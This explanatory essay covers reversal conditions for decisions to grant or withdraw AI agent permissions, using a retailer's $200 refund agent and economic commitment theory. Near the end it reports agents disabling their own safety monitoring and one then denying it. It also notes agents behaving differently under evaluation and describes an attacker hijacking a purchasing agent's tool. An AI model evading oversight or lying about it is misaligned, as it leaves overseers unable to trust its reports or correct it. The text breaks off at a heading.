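# Reversal conditions for decisions to adopt or reject AI agent capabilities

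## What is a reversal condition, and which decisions about AI agents need one?

A reversal condition is a statement, written when someone makes a decision, of what evidence would change that decision and what would happen next. For AI agents, the decisions include whether to let an agent send payments, edit files or deal with customers, and when to take that power away. They are based on what people know about the agent at the time, which can be out of date within months.

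An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending payments, over several steps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system in which a language model (the software behind chatbots) chooses the actions, their order and their number during the task. An agent doing a financial analyst's work might query a database, fetch market prices, run a calculation and email the result, without anyone specifying that sequence beforehand. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots because their models produce text but do not control a workflow. An agent is harder to approve than ordinary software because its steps aren't fixed in advance. Emailing a table of figures is harmless if the figures came from a public source but a serious breach if they came from the payroll, so a list of permitted steps is not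 enough to prevent harm.

A developer is a company that builds and releases AI models. An operator is an organisation that uses an agent in its own business or service. Operators often build on a developer's toolkit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares what several of these toolkits supply and what the operator still has to add. OpenAI's toolkit includes checks on an agent's inputs and outputs and a trace of each run, but the operator must add enforcement at the level of individual actions. A spending limit is enforcement of this kind, so an operator that wants one should expect to build it.

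### What an agent can do and what it may do

People use "capability" to mean either a model's ability, which testing reveals, or a permission that an operator grants and can withdraw.

Tests can underestimate or overestimate a model's ability. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Holden Karnofsky points out that a model may seem to lack an ability until someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it more tools. A model may also pass a test because it has memorised similar tasks, and then fail on new ones. Operators don't face this uncertainty about permissions, because they write the permissions themselves.

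Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe how ExxonMobil, where they work, grades each system on two five-step scales, one for what it can do (C1 to C5) and one for what it may do (A1 to A5). At A2 the agent recommends actions and people carry them out. At A3 the agent acts under supervision, and each action must have a person's approval, be reversible, or come with some other means of limiting the harm. At A4 people set the goal and the limits but no longer watch the steps.

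One of the company's agents finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4, meaning it can plan and finish the whole job, but the company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair can corrupt other systems that use the same data. Another agent helps engineers who have about 20,000 field reports to review each year. It could act under supervision, but the company limits it to giving advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

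The company can move the data agent back from A3 to A2 without testing its abilities again, so the permission is easy to reverse. It is less clear what would prompt the move. Zheng and colleagues mention maturing infrastructure, growing confidence and changing operating conditions, but they give no measurement for any of them.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) also separates autonomy from capability, treating autonomy as a design choice. A very capable agent can stop at regular intervals for a person's feedback, while a weaker one can run alone on a narrow, simple task. Yet according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. An operator who grants a permission because of a high benchmark score likewise confuses capability with autonomy.

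Withdrawing a permission also requires a change to the control system that enforces it, because editing the agent's instructions is not enough. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that instructions may steer an agent but do not by themselves create an enforceable boundary. In its example, a research agent could construct a valid order to a stockbroker, but a separate control system forbids it to place one.

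### The refund decision

Suppose a retailer's customer-service agent looks up orders and drafts refunds for staff to approve. The retailer must decide whether to let the agent issue refunds of up to $200 without human approval. The retailer is the operator, and the company that supplies the model is the developer. On ExxonMobil's scale, this is roughly a move from A2 to A3. The $200 ceiling limits the harm, which matters because the retailer cannot easily recover money it has paid out.

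In *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, an undated post on a forum of the shopping platform Shopify, someone building a refund agent proposes a hard cap of $200 or the value of the order, a receipt for every action, and an automatic pause after a streak of errors. The pause is nearly a complete reversal condition, but it still needs a set number of errors and a condition for restarting the agent.

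The retailer could record its decision like this:

> The agent may issue refunds of up to $200 without human approval, starting on Monday.

Or like this:

> The agent may issue refunds of up to $200 without human approval, starting Monday. Each week the finance team checks a sample of those refunds. If the error rate in the sample is higher than the staff's error rate in the quarter before the change, the head of customer service must that same day restore human approval for every refund.

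The longer version has a trigger, which describes the evidence, a threshold the measurement must reach (here, the staff's own earlier error rate), an action, and a person. It would still need real numbers before anyone could use it, starting with the sample size. But a finance clerk who had never met the people behind the decision could tell roughly when the permission ought to end, which they couldn't do from the short version.

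Much published advice falls between the two. OpenAI's guide tells operators to keep people involved in high-risk actions, such as large refunds, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". This resembles a condition, but the guide gives no measure of confidence, so two managers could both accept it and still disagree about whether it had been met.

### Four forms of condition

An if-then commitment is a promise about a model's abilities, usually made by developers. Under the formula in Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y (measures that lower the risk from X) must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development if they are not. In the primer's main example, the capability is advising a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The safeguards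 are a way of releasing the model that reliably keeps users from getting such advice, and storage secure enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the model. Karnofsky likes such commitments partly because people who disagree about how soon the danger will come can still agree on them.

A promotion gate is the evidence an agent must produce before it moves to a wider stage of use. A rollback is a return to an earlier version, permission level or manual process, and a rollback trigger is the evidence that prompts one. Both ideas come from software engineering. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* applies them to agents. It recommends starting a new version on a small share of traffic and widening its use only when quality measurements show no problems. If those measurements later cross a set threshold, an alarm can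 start the rollback automatically.

AWS advises the team to roll back to a version it has explicitly marked as good. The version running just before the fault may have gone live only an hour earlier and not yet been shown to work reliably. The guidance applies to tool permissions and the thresholds for calling in a human as well as to software, so it would cover the retailer's $200 limit.

A sunset clause ends a permission or a ban on a set date unless someone renews it. Unlike other reversal conditions, it depends on a date rather than on a measurement reaching a certain level. It still counts as one because the outcome is fixed in advance, and anyone who wants to keep the old decision has to make the case for it again.

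| Form | What sets it off | What changes | Who acts | If nobody gathers any evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment | A model reaches a stated capability | Stated safeguards go in, or the model waits | The developer | The model goes out with the safeguards it already had |
| Promotion gate | The agent meets a standard at its present stage | The permission widens | The operator | The permission stays narrow |
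| Rollback trigger | Results cross a danger level | The permission narrows, or an earlier version returns | The operator, or an automatic alarm | The permission stays wide |
| Sunset clause | A date arrives | The permission or ban ends | Whoever wants it renewed | The permission or ban ends anyway |

The last column matters because teams get busy and postpone tests, so a condition should be judged partly by what happens when it is neglected. A neglected promotion gate leaves the retailer with more manual work than it needs, while a neglected rollback trigger lets an agent keep paying out money with nobody checking. A neglected sunset clause restores human approval if it ends a permission, but removes it if it ends a ban.

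The retailer will mostly write gates, rollback triggers and sunset clauses. If-then commitments affect it indirectly, when its AI developer holds back a model or releases one with tighter limits.

Some common provisions, such as review dates and sunset clauses, resemble reversal conditions but do less. "We will look at this again in June" is a review date. Without criteria attached, it commits the retailer only to holding a meeting, which can end in any decision, including to meet again later. A sunset clause for the same date would end the permission that day unless someone had renewed it.

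General monitoring supplies evidence but doesn't specify what to do in response. A dashboard can show refund errors climbing for weeks while everyone who looks at it assumes someone else is dealing with them. A statement of risk appetite is even further from a reversal condition. "We accept low financial risk in customer service" is a fair starting point for choosing a threshold, but it includes no measurement or response, and a manager could cite it to justify either keeping the agent or switching it off.

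### Refusals, and how quickly decisions go stale

A decision to reject a capability needs a reversal condition too, even if refusing seems like the safe default, because it also rests on evidence that can become outdated. If the retailer rejects the agent because it misread the returns policy in a spring trial, that result may no longer hold by summer, since the model behind the agent may have changed.

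Refusals are also harder to correct. An agent with permission to issue refunds produces a record, and its mistakes turn up in the accounts and in customers' complaints. An agent without the permission produces no such record, so nothing in the ordinary run of business would tell the retailer that its refusal had become a mistake. A condition on a refusal therefore has to include some way of collecting the missing evidence:

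> The agent may not issue refunds without human approval. It continues to draft them, and staff record whether each draft was right. If the drafts' error rate over one quarter is no higher than that of the staff's own decisions, the head of customer service lets the agent issue refunds of up to $200 without approval.

Retailers also face this kind of choice about the agents their customers use. These agents can now fill a basket and pay, and PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes retailers deciding whether and how to allow them.

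Approvals become outdated for a different reason, which is that what the operator approved changes. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), on agents that hold and spend money, calls for continued checks because agents may update, change tools, switch to another company's model or meet parties they have not dealt with before. An agent approved in March may in effect be a different agent by September. The toolkits also change every quarter, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

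AI agents' handling of refunds has advanced quickly. On November 30, 2025, AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) announced that AI agents on its call-centre service could use a standard method of connecting to outside tools, for example to process a refund without human intervention. Exactly a year later, Wheatley (2026), in *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now*, reported that AWS was updating the service so that an agent could verify the order, confirm that the wrong item went out, generate the return address and issue the refund. The agent calls in a person only when the refund exceeds a limit the company has pre-approved or the case needs human judgement. Before this update, according to Wheatley, a return meant bringing in a human and often putting the customer on hold.

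If a retailer on that service had refused the permission in October 2026 because the agent could not complete a return, that reason would have disappeared within weeks. The launch was a good reason to run the trial again, but not yet a reason to grant the permission. The 2025 announcement had already advertised refunds without a human, and a year later returns were still going to staff, so there can be a long gap between what a vendor announces and what an agent does in practice. The only accuracy figure in Wheatley's report, above 90%, comes from AWS itself and is for guessing why a customer is calling, not for paying the right customer the right amount.

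Some decisions don't need a reversal condition. If an agent only looks up the status of orders, a mistake does little harm and the retailer can easily reverse its decision at any time. A retailer that wants its customers to deal with people, however well the agent performs, should say so, because a threshold would imply that some result could change its mind. Reversal conditions are useful when a decision depends on how well an agent currently performs and a wrong decision could do damage before anyone noticed. The refund permission fits that description. Each mistake is capped at $200, but the agent can make a great many of them over a weekend.

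## Why commit in advance instead of judging when the evidence arrives?

Instead of setting a reversal condition, the retailer in the refund example could have its head of customer service look at the errors each week and decide what to do. By October that person would know things about the agent that nobody knew when the permission began, so tying October's decision to a rule written in the spring needs some justification.

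### Plans that their makers later abandon

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when announced but no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain. A government that doesn't want houses built there would like people to believe it will never pay for flood defences. But once the houses exist, building dams is better than letting them flood. People foresee this and build the houses, and the government then builds the dams.

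Patents have the same structure. The promise of a patent encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, the public would gain more if anyone could copy it. A government that decided each case on its merits at that point would never grant a patent, and inventors would stop relying on the promise.

Kydland and Prescott show the problem formally with two periods. Let S measure how well society does, p₂ the policy in the later period, and x₁ and x₂ what people do in the earlier and later periods. A change in p₂ affects S in two ways:

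> D = ∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂)
>
> E = (∂x₁/∂p₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

D is the effect of the policy once it arrives, and E is its effect through what people did beforehand because they expected it. The best plan sets D + E = 0. But a policymaker who waits until the later period sets D = 0, because the earlier behaviour, x₁, can no longer change. The two choices are the same only if E is zero, either because expectations didn't affect x₁ or because x₁ didn't matter.

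Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on the goal and that the policymaker weighs the whole future correctly, so their argument does not depend on the policymaker being short-sighted or selfish. The prize committee's summary for their shared Nobel Prize (2004) lists tax rates and monetary policy among the decisions affected. A central bank, for example, can reduce unemployment for a while by letting prices rise faster than people expect. But people learn to expect the faster rise, and the country ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment than if a rule had forced the bank to keep prices stable.

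Time inconsistency is a reason to write a reversal condition for an AI agent only if the condition would change what other people expect the decision-maker to do, and therefore how they act. The retailer's staff, for example, might stop training people to handle refunds if they expect that nobody will ever restore human approval. By October there may be nobody left to take the work back, and keeping a mediocre agent could then be the best option. If the staff had believed that the retailer would act on a reversal condition, they would have kept people trained to take over. Likewise, a safeguards team has less reason to hurry if it expects the developer to release the model on schedule whatever happens.

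### Staying with a failing choice

Psychologists have suggested a reason to commit in advance that doesn't depend on anyone else's expectations. People tend to put more into a failing course of action when they are personally responsible for choosing it, which is called escalation of commitment. The standard demonstration is an experiment Barry Staw published in 1976.

In Staw's experiment, participants played an executive at a company with falling income. Some chose which of its two product divisions would get $10 million, while others learned that somebody else had already chosen. All of them then saw five years of results. Half saw the chosen division recover while the other kept losing money, and half saw the reverse. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the divisions. People gave far more to a failing division if they had picked it themselves.

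Later attempts to repeat the result have been less successful. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran the experiment in Polish with 365 people, about 50% more than Staw had. Responsibility for the first choice made no detectable difference (p = 0.83), and neither did responsibility combined with bad results (p = 0.70). Instead, participants gave more money to whichever division was doing better. Staw had asked participants who had made the first choice to justify it, but the Polish team did not, which might matter.

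FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a replication atlas entry, lists two attempts to repeat Staw's study, one failed and one with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. Using the methods of experimental economics, Martens and Orzen (2021) found in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* that people did react differently to bad news when they had made the original investment and the news came with a financial loss. So the bias probably exists in some settings but is less dependable than Staw's result suggests. A manager whose own decision is visibly losing the company money is in roughly the setting where Martens and Orzen found it.

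Even if the bias is real, writing down a condition may not remove it. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* describes experiments in which senior executives showed a strong tendency to stick with failing new products, and tests five remedies. Better information did not help much, and neither did having the executives commit at launch to a stopping rule they wrote themselves. Having a new person make the decision worked best, marginally ahead of setting a stopping rule for the executives in advance, but neither removed the bias completely.

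That is a problem for the refund condition drafted earlier, because the head of customer service presumably wanted the agent and must also restrict it. On this evidence, the retailer should have someone else, perhaps the finance director, set the threshold or make the decision when errors rise. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this kind of separation in a working organisation and found conditional support for it.

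### Fixing the criteria before the results

Scientists have a similar practice called preregistration. Before collecting data, they record their hypothesis, how many people they will study, whose answers they will exclude and how they will analyse the rest. Without such a record, they can make each of those choices after seeing which one gives the result they hoped for, perhaps without realising it.

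In the Polish replication, for example, Białek and colleagues began with 425 participants and dropped 60 who finished in under 200 seconds or took more than 3,000. They included no attention checks, and they seem to have chosen these limits after seeing how long people took. The limits are reasonable, and the team published its data, but a sceptical reader would have to reanalyse those data to find out whether the choice affected the results.

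In a stricter version of preregistration, reviewers judge the plan before the study takes place. *Reply to decision letter #187* comes from one such review, of a plan to repeat experiments from 2001. The editor could offer acceptance in principle based on the plan. By the next round, according to *Reply to decision letter #187 R&R2*, the researchers had doubled the planned sample to 1,212 and added comprehension questions to decide whom to exclude. Because they had not yet run the study, they could not have known how either change would affect the result.

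Suppose the retailer's staff used to get 3% of refunds wrong, and the finance team finds 14 errors in a sample of 400 of the agent's refunds, or 3.5%. Somebody argues that three of the errors shouldn't count because they happened during a confusing promotion. Without those three refunds the rate is 11 in 397, or 2.8%, and the agent stays. The exclusion may be fair, but if the retailer had written it down beforehand, it would have had to define "confusing promotion" without knowing whose errors the definition would excuse.

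The analogy has a limit. A researcher who thinks of a better analysis later can report it next to the planned one and let readers decide, but the retailer has to either restrict the agent or leave it running.

A written condition also helps people other than the decision-maker. The agent's supplier knows what error rate it has to achieve, the staffing manager can work out how many people to keep trained, and an auditor can compare the sample with the threshold without reconstructing anyone's reasoning. Developers can also use such conditions to plan. In the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments, Karnofsky describes a company that forecasts when its models will reach a dangerous capability and works backwards to the staff it needs to have safeguards ready by then. Anthropic had said that several of its teams, including security, had to greatly increase hiring for this reason.

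### What a fixed rule gets wrong

Defenders of discretion argue that nobody can foresee everything. Kydland and Prescott partly answer this by pointing out that a rule can specify different actions for different observable events. A reversal condition is such a rule, but it can't cover events its author never imagined. Suppose a fault at the retailer's payment company duplicates hundreds of refunds in the week before Christmas. The measured error rate rises sharply, the condition requires staff to approve every refund, and thousands of customers wait for their money because of a problem the agent didn't cause.

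Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, considered central banks facing shocks so rare that nobody has worked out the proper response. They favoured combining a simple, verifiable rule with some discretion when waiting to learn is harmful and time inconsistency is also a serious problem. Orphanides (1999) likewise found that when discretion brings useful flexibility, a rule is best only in certain circumstances.

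Another difficulty is that early measurements are often poor. In 2024 Karnofsky warned that many of the tests then used for dangerous AI capabilities could look ill-conceived after another year or two. A developer that ties its future conduct to such a test may be relying on a result that means very little. Karnofsky also thought that advance commitments suit some risks badly, especially those that build up over many small incidents, where it may be better to notice problems and react. Refund errors accumulate this way, but they are easy to count, so checking a weekly sample against a threshold is itself a fairly good way to notice problems.

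Committing in advance can also do harm when the rule has become wrong and people still follow it. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, who ran experiments with innovation managers, distinguish between persisting with a failing project and abandoning a promising one too early. The psychological case for commitment mostly concerns persistence. A strict stopping rule reduces persistence, but partly by making people give up on projects that would have worked.

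### Comparing a rule with a biased manager

A small example with invented numbers shows when each approach does better. Suppose the refund error rate crosses its threshold 100 times across a large chain of shops, and that the causes are as follows:

- In 20 cases it is a false alarm. Restricting the agent wastes $4,000 of staff time.
- In 50 cases the agent has a mild fault. Leaving it running costs $3,000 more than restricting it.
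- In 30 cases the agent has a serious fault. Leaving it running costs $12,000 more than restricting it.

A strict rule uses only the error rate, so it restricts the agent every time. Each of the 20 false alarms wastes $4,000, for a total loss of $80,000.

The manager can tell the three cases apart but is biased, and values keeping the agent at $5,000 more than it is really worth. The manager correctly ignores the false alarms and acts on the serious faults, but keeps the agent when the fault is mild, because the imagined $5,000 outweighs the real $3,000 loss. This mistake happens 50 times and costs $150,000 in total. The rule does better despite using less information.

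If 50 of the 100 cases are false alarms and only 20 are mild faults, the rule loses $200,000 and the manager loses $60,000. With these costs and 30 serious faults, the two approaches break even at 30 false alarms. A manager with a bias below $3,000 would make no mistakes, while one with a bias above $12,000 would leave even the serious faults running. The case for a strict rule is therefore strongest when the measurement is accurate and the person in charge is heavily biased.

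### Escape clauses

In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann published a model of a middle course between committing in advance and judging at the time. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This keeps inflation low on average, but the banker responds too little when something unexpected hits the economy. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, although using it would also harm the government. In ordinary times that harm outweighs the benefit of dismissal, so the banker can act independently. In an extreme shock the benefit would outweigh the harm, and the banker, knowing this, does what the government wants.

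The penalty for dismissal is the most important part of this model. Without it, the government would interfere whenever it felt tempted, but if dismissal were impossible, policy would stay rigid in a crisis. An escape clause is a stated circumstance in which a commitment need not be kept. Lohmann's version does not require listing the emergencies in advance, because the penalty for overriding the commitment discourages its use in small emergencies.

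Similarly, the retailer could let the manager keep the agent running after an alarm on condition that the manager pays for an outside check and explains the decision to the finance director, at a total cost of $2,500. In the original example, the manager would pay this after a false alarm, when keeping the agent seems worth $9,000 (the real $4,000 plus the bias), but not after a mild fault, when it seems worth only $2,000. The total loss is then 20 × $2,500, or $50,000.

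| Per 100 alarms, 30 of them serious faults | Strict rule | Manager decides freely | Rule with a $2,500 override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 false alarms, bias of $5,000 | $80,000 | $150,000 | **$50,000** |
| 50 false alarms, bias of $5,000 | $200,000 | **$60,000** | $125,000 |
| 20 false alarms, bias of $13,000 | **$80,000** | $510,000 | $325,000 |

The override is not always the best choice. If half the alarms are false, paying $2,500 each time to ignore them costs more than trusting the manager. A manager with a bias of $13,000 will pay the fee to keep agents with mild faults running, so a strict rule is safer for that manager.

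Real escape clauses tend to be less precise than this. According to *Inflation Range Targets with Hard Edges*, those central banks use are usually hard to interpret and leave a lot to discretion. It proposes a fixed range for inflation instead. The central bank is fully independent while inflation stays inside the range. If a large shock pushes inflation outside it, the government may overrule the bank unless the bank changes its policy to meet the government's concerns. Everyone can see whether inflation has left the range. People can argue indefinitely about whether circumstances are "exceptional", so a retailer that wants an escape clause should avoid that word.

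### Committing before the danger is real

Karnofsky's case for if-then commitments starts from a different problem, which is how to prepare for a danger that may be years away without giving up the benefits of AI in the meantime. Under a conditional commitment, the developer has to do little beyond running tests until a model gets close to having the dangerous capability. Good tests are expensive, and the developer may have to pause when warning signs appear, before anyone is certain that the model has the capability. But this is much less burdensome than requiring the strongest safeguards for every model from the start.

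Karnofsky also saw voluntary commitments as a prototype for regulation. Developers would try different tests and safeguards and learn which were practical. Industry standards and outside audits would follow, and governments could then pass laws requiring the practices that had worked, perhaps in as little as two years or so. California and New York have since passed laws that require developers to have safety frameworks and follow them, although developers write the frameworks themselves.

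This argument can succeed even if the early commitments are flawed, because regulators can still learn from a failed test or an unworkable safeguard. But the argument gives less reason to rely on any particular commitment while the experiment is under way. Karnofsky allowed for that by suggesting an escape clause that would release developers from their commitments if a rival that had made no such commitment came close to building more capable models.

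### Can a promise bind someone who can rewrite it?

Critics object that a commitment isn't binding if whoever made it can change it at will. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from its policy in 2026. If a company will keep a promise only as long as it wants to, the promise adds nothing to the company's judgement at the time. Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example supports the objection. A government can't keep people from building houses on a flood plain by announcing that it won't build dams, because it remains free to build them later.

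The usual reply is that breaking a promise still carries a penalty. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, point out that the penalty is larger for stronger commitments, which is a key reason why policymakers avoid making them. They would have no reason to hold back if they could break such promises without penalty. In a later article, Lohmann criticises models that treat the political penalty for overriding an institution as either zero or infinite. The actual penalty depends on whether an audience notices the breach and punishes it.

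A promise can therefore be useful even if its maker sometimes breaks it. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models a central bank that breaks its promises with a fixed probability, which the public knows. Full commitment means a probability of zero, and complete discretion means a probability of one. In the refund example, suppose the manager with the $5,000 bias obeys the strict rule three times out of four and otherwise does as they like. With 20 false alarms, the expected loss is $97,500, compared with $80,000 if the rule always holds and $150,000 if there is no rule.

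The strength of a promise then depends largely on its audience. Lohmann notes that some breaches damage an institution's credibility while others pass because nobody cares enough to object. The manager can drop a condition kept in private notes without explaining it to anyone. If the finance team, the refund staff and the supplier have all read it, dropping it means an awkward conversation, and that may well be enough to overcome a reluctance to admit a mistake about refunds. Such awkwardness is much less likely to outweigh the revenue an AI developer would lose by holding back a model. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that voluntary commitments should not be relied on in the long run to stop companies racing towards large commercial opportunities.

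## What must a usable condition say?

The refund condition drafted earlier has a trigger, a threshold, an action and a person responsible, but the retailer's staff would soon face questions it doesn't answer. If the agent sends the right amount to the wrong card, is that an error? What happens in a week when nobody has time to check the sample? Once staff are approving every refund again, what would the agent have to do before it could issue refunds without approval?

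A complete condition states the belief behind the decision, the measurement and its data source, the threshold, the time window, who decides, and the action and its deadline. It also covers missing or disputed measurements, restarting the agent, and changes to the condition itself.

### The belief and the measurement

The retailer might believe that the agent applies the returns policy about as well as the staff do, and that no single mistake can cost more than $200. If nobody writes down these reasons for the permission, they can stop being true without setting off any trigger. Suppose the IT team later connects the agent to the loyalty scheme, so that one mistake can also give away thousands of points. The second belief is now false, even though the error rate hasn't changed.

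The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber agencies, describes a scenario in which a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can now approve payments. The company may have had good reason to approve the agent when no other system relied on it. If it had recorded that assumption, whoever connected the next agent would have had a reason to review the permissions again.

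The measurement needs a definition precise enough for two people to get the same number from the same sample. One clerk might count a refund paid two days after the returns deadline as an error, and another might count it as good service. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* warns that approvers without stated criteria make inconsistent decisions. The retailer could have an employee decide each sampled case without seeing the agent's answer, and count the refund as wrong if the employee would have refused it or paid less. The sample should come from real refunds because, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre points out, agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

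### Deriving the threshold from costs

Without a threshold, people argue about whether things are bad enough to act. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, on emergency procedures for when agents fail, lists this as a common cause of delay. For a power like issuing refunds, the retailer can calculate a threshold.

Let b be what the agent saves on each refund, after the cost of checking its work. Let L be the cost of a wrong refund, and p the share of refunds that are wrong. On average the agent gains b − pL per refund, so it breaks even when

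> p = b / L

If b is $4 and L is $200, the break-even error rate is 2%. At 1% the agent saves $2 per refund, and at 3% it loses $2.

Here p includes only errors that staff would have avoided. By this calculation, the condition drafted earlier is too strict, because it restricts the agent if it does any worse than the staff. If staff get 3% of refunds wrong and the agent gets 3.5% wrong, the extra errors cost $1 per refund, and the agent still saves $4.

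The result is sensitive to L. Setting L at $200 assumes every mistake is the largest the agent can make. If the average wrong refund costs $50, break-even is 8%. A retailer may prefer the cautious figure, but it should know that it would give up savings whenever the error rate falls between the two break-even rates.

Switching back and forth also costs money. To restore human approval, the retailer has to rearrange shifts and perhaps hire temporary staff, and to restart the agent it has to test it again and undo those arrangements. Suppose each switch costs K = $10,000 and the retailer expects N = 10,000 more refunds over the period it is planning for, so that a switch costs $1 per refund. Stopping the agent pays only if the losses it prevents exceed the cost of the switch:

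> N(pL − b) > K, so p > (b + K/N) / L = $5 / $200 = 2.5%

Restarting pays only if the savings exceed the same cost:

> N(b − pL) > K, so p < (b − K/N) / L = $3 / $200 = 1.5%

If the agent's error rate is between 1.5% and 2.5%, the retailer should leave things as they are. If a running agent has an error rate of 2.3%, keeping it loses $6,000 over the 10,000 refunds, but stopping it costs $10,000. If a stopped agent has an error rate of 1.8%, restarting it would save $4,000 but also cost $10,000.

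With a single threshold at 2%, an agent with error rates of 2.1%, 1.9%, 2.2% and 1.8% over four weeks would cause four switches, costing $40,000. At 400 refunds a week, the retailer would have lost only $160 in even the worst of those weeks.

The gap depends on how many refunds are still to come:

| Refunds still to come | Cost of one switch, per refund | Stop above | Restart below |
|---|---|---|---|
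| 100,000 | $0.10 | 2.05% | 1.95% |
| 10,000 | $1 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 5,000 | $2 | 3% | 1% |
| 2,000 | $5 | 4.5% | Never |

In the last row, even a flawless agent would not earn back the cost of restarting it. The formulas assume a constant error rate. If a fault often clears up by itself within days, waiting has some value, so the gap should be wider.

### Harm that has no usable price

This method fails when the possible harm is catastrophic. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looks for threats with a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion. If an agent saves $4 per task and a failure would cost $10 billion, the agent breaks even at one failure per 2.5 billion tasks. Nobody could check that rate by sampling, and there is no past record to estimate it from because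 the systems don't exist yet. A trigger based on an error rate also can't be met until errors have happened, which is too late if the first is a catastrophe.

The company's own calculation would also be biased. A company worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so it would set L far too low and leave the rest of the damage to other people.

Other harms are smaller, but there is no agreed way to put a figure on them. Karnofsky finds it difficult to do so for the systematic manipulation of an election. A retailer would have the same difficulty if its agent showed one customer another customer's home address. A single event can be a usable threshold for such harms. If even one event would be too many, the threshold has to be an agent's ability that would make the harm possible.

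Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through that marriage, uses "tripwire" for an ability that should set off strong and possibly expensive safeguards. A good one meets five criteria:

- It is connected to a plausible account of how the harm would happen.
- Reducing the risk could require safeguards that are hard to put in place.
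- Without them, the damage could be very high.
- Its description is specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
- The ability might emerge relatively soon.

The refund agent fails the second and third criteria. Restoring human approval takes a day, and the losses are small. By Karnofsky's reasoning, a company should adopt a quick, cheap safeguard as soon as the risk seems at all plausible, without an elaborate advance commitment. The second criterion therefore helps developers decide where to focus their effort, but a retailer still needs a written condition for such a safeguard, because the people in charge may be reluctant to act.

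The fourth criterion applies to both. For each tripwire, Karnofsky proposes describing a limit eval, the hardest test that anyone could in principle run. For biological weapons, researchers might ask novices to complete a safe laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Developers can then design tests that are easier to run and that measure skills the hard task requires. A model that fails one of these tests probably lacks the dangerous ability, but passing doesn't show that it has it. If a model does well on the limit eval, the developer has no practical way left to show that it is safe, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should then act as though the tripwire may have been crossed. The retailer's limit eval is to have staff check a few months of real refund drafts.

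These criteria help with the belief, the measurement and the threshold. They offer little help in choosing who decides or by when, because Karnofsky deliberately leaves out enforcement and accountability.

### The time window and the data source

An error rate means little without a period to measure it over. If the agent gets one of its first ten refunds wrong, its error rate is 10%, and a condition that sets no period might stop it after only those ten refunds.

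Averaging over every refund the agent has issued causes the opposite problem. Suppose the agent has issued 10,000 refunds with 1% of them wrong, and a fault then raises the rate to 10%. The lifetime average would not reach 2.5% until the agent had issued another 2,000 refunds. At 400 a week, that takes five weeks and costs the retailer $32,000. An average over the latest four weeks would reach 3.25% after the first week of the fault.

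AWS gives "agent error rate exceeds 50% for 15 minutes" as an example of a clear trigger. It has a threshold and a window, but it suits a much busier system than a retailer with 400 refunds a week, which would usually have one or none in 15 minutes. The 50% threshold is also meant for an agent that has broken down, so an agent with a 10% error rate would lose $16 on every refund without ever reaching it. The retailer needs a slow trigger for gradual decline and a fast one for a sudden fault, such as a limit on the agent's total daily payout. The sample size depends on how sure the retailer wants to be before it acts.

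The data should come from somewhere the agent can't alter. In the purchasing scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the attacker acts under the agent's identity, so the activity logs look legitimate and the company takes longer to notice. Agents can also interfere with monitoring without an attacker. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it. For refunds, the payment company's records are a better source than the agent's account of what it paid.

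A retailer that relies on its supplier's monitoring should check what that monitoring covers. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of technical documentation, describes a service that looks for agents departing from their instructions. The service can stop an agent with some types of connection between the customer's software and the model, but with others it only sends an alert, and it does not cover one older type at all. A retailer using that older type would see no alerts and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

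### The person, the action and the deadline

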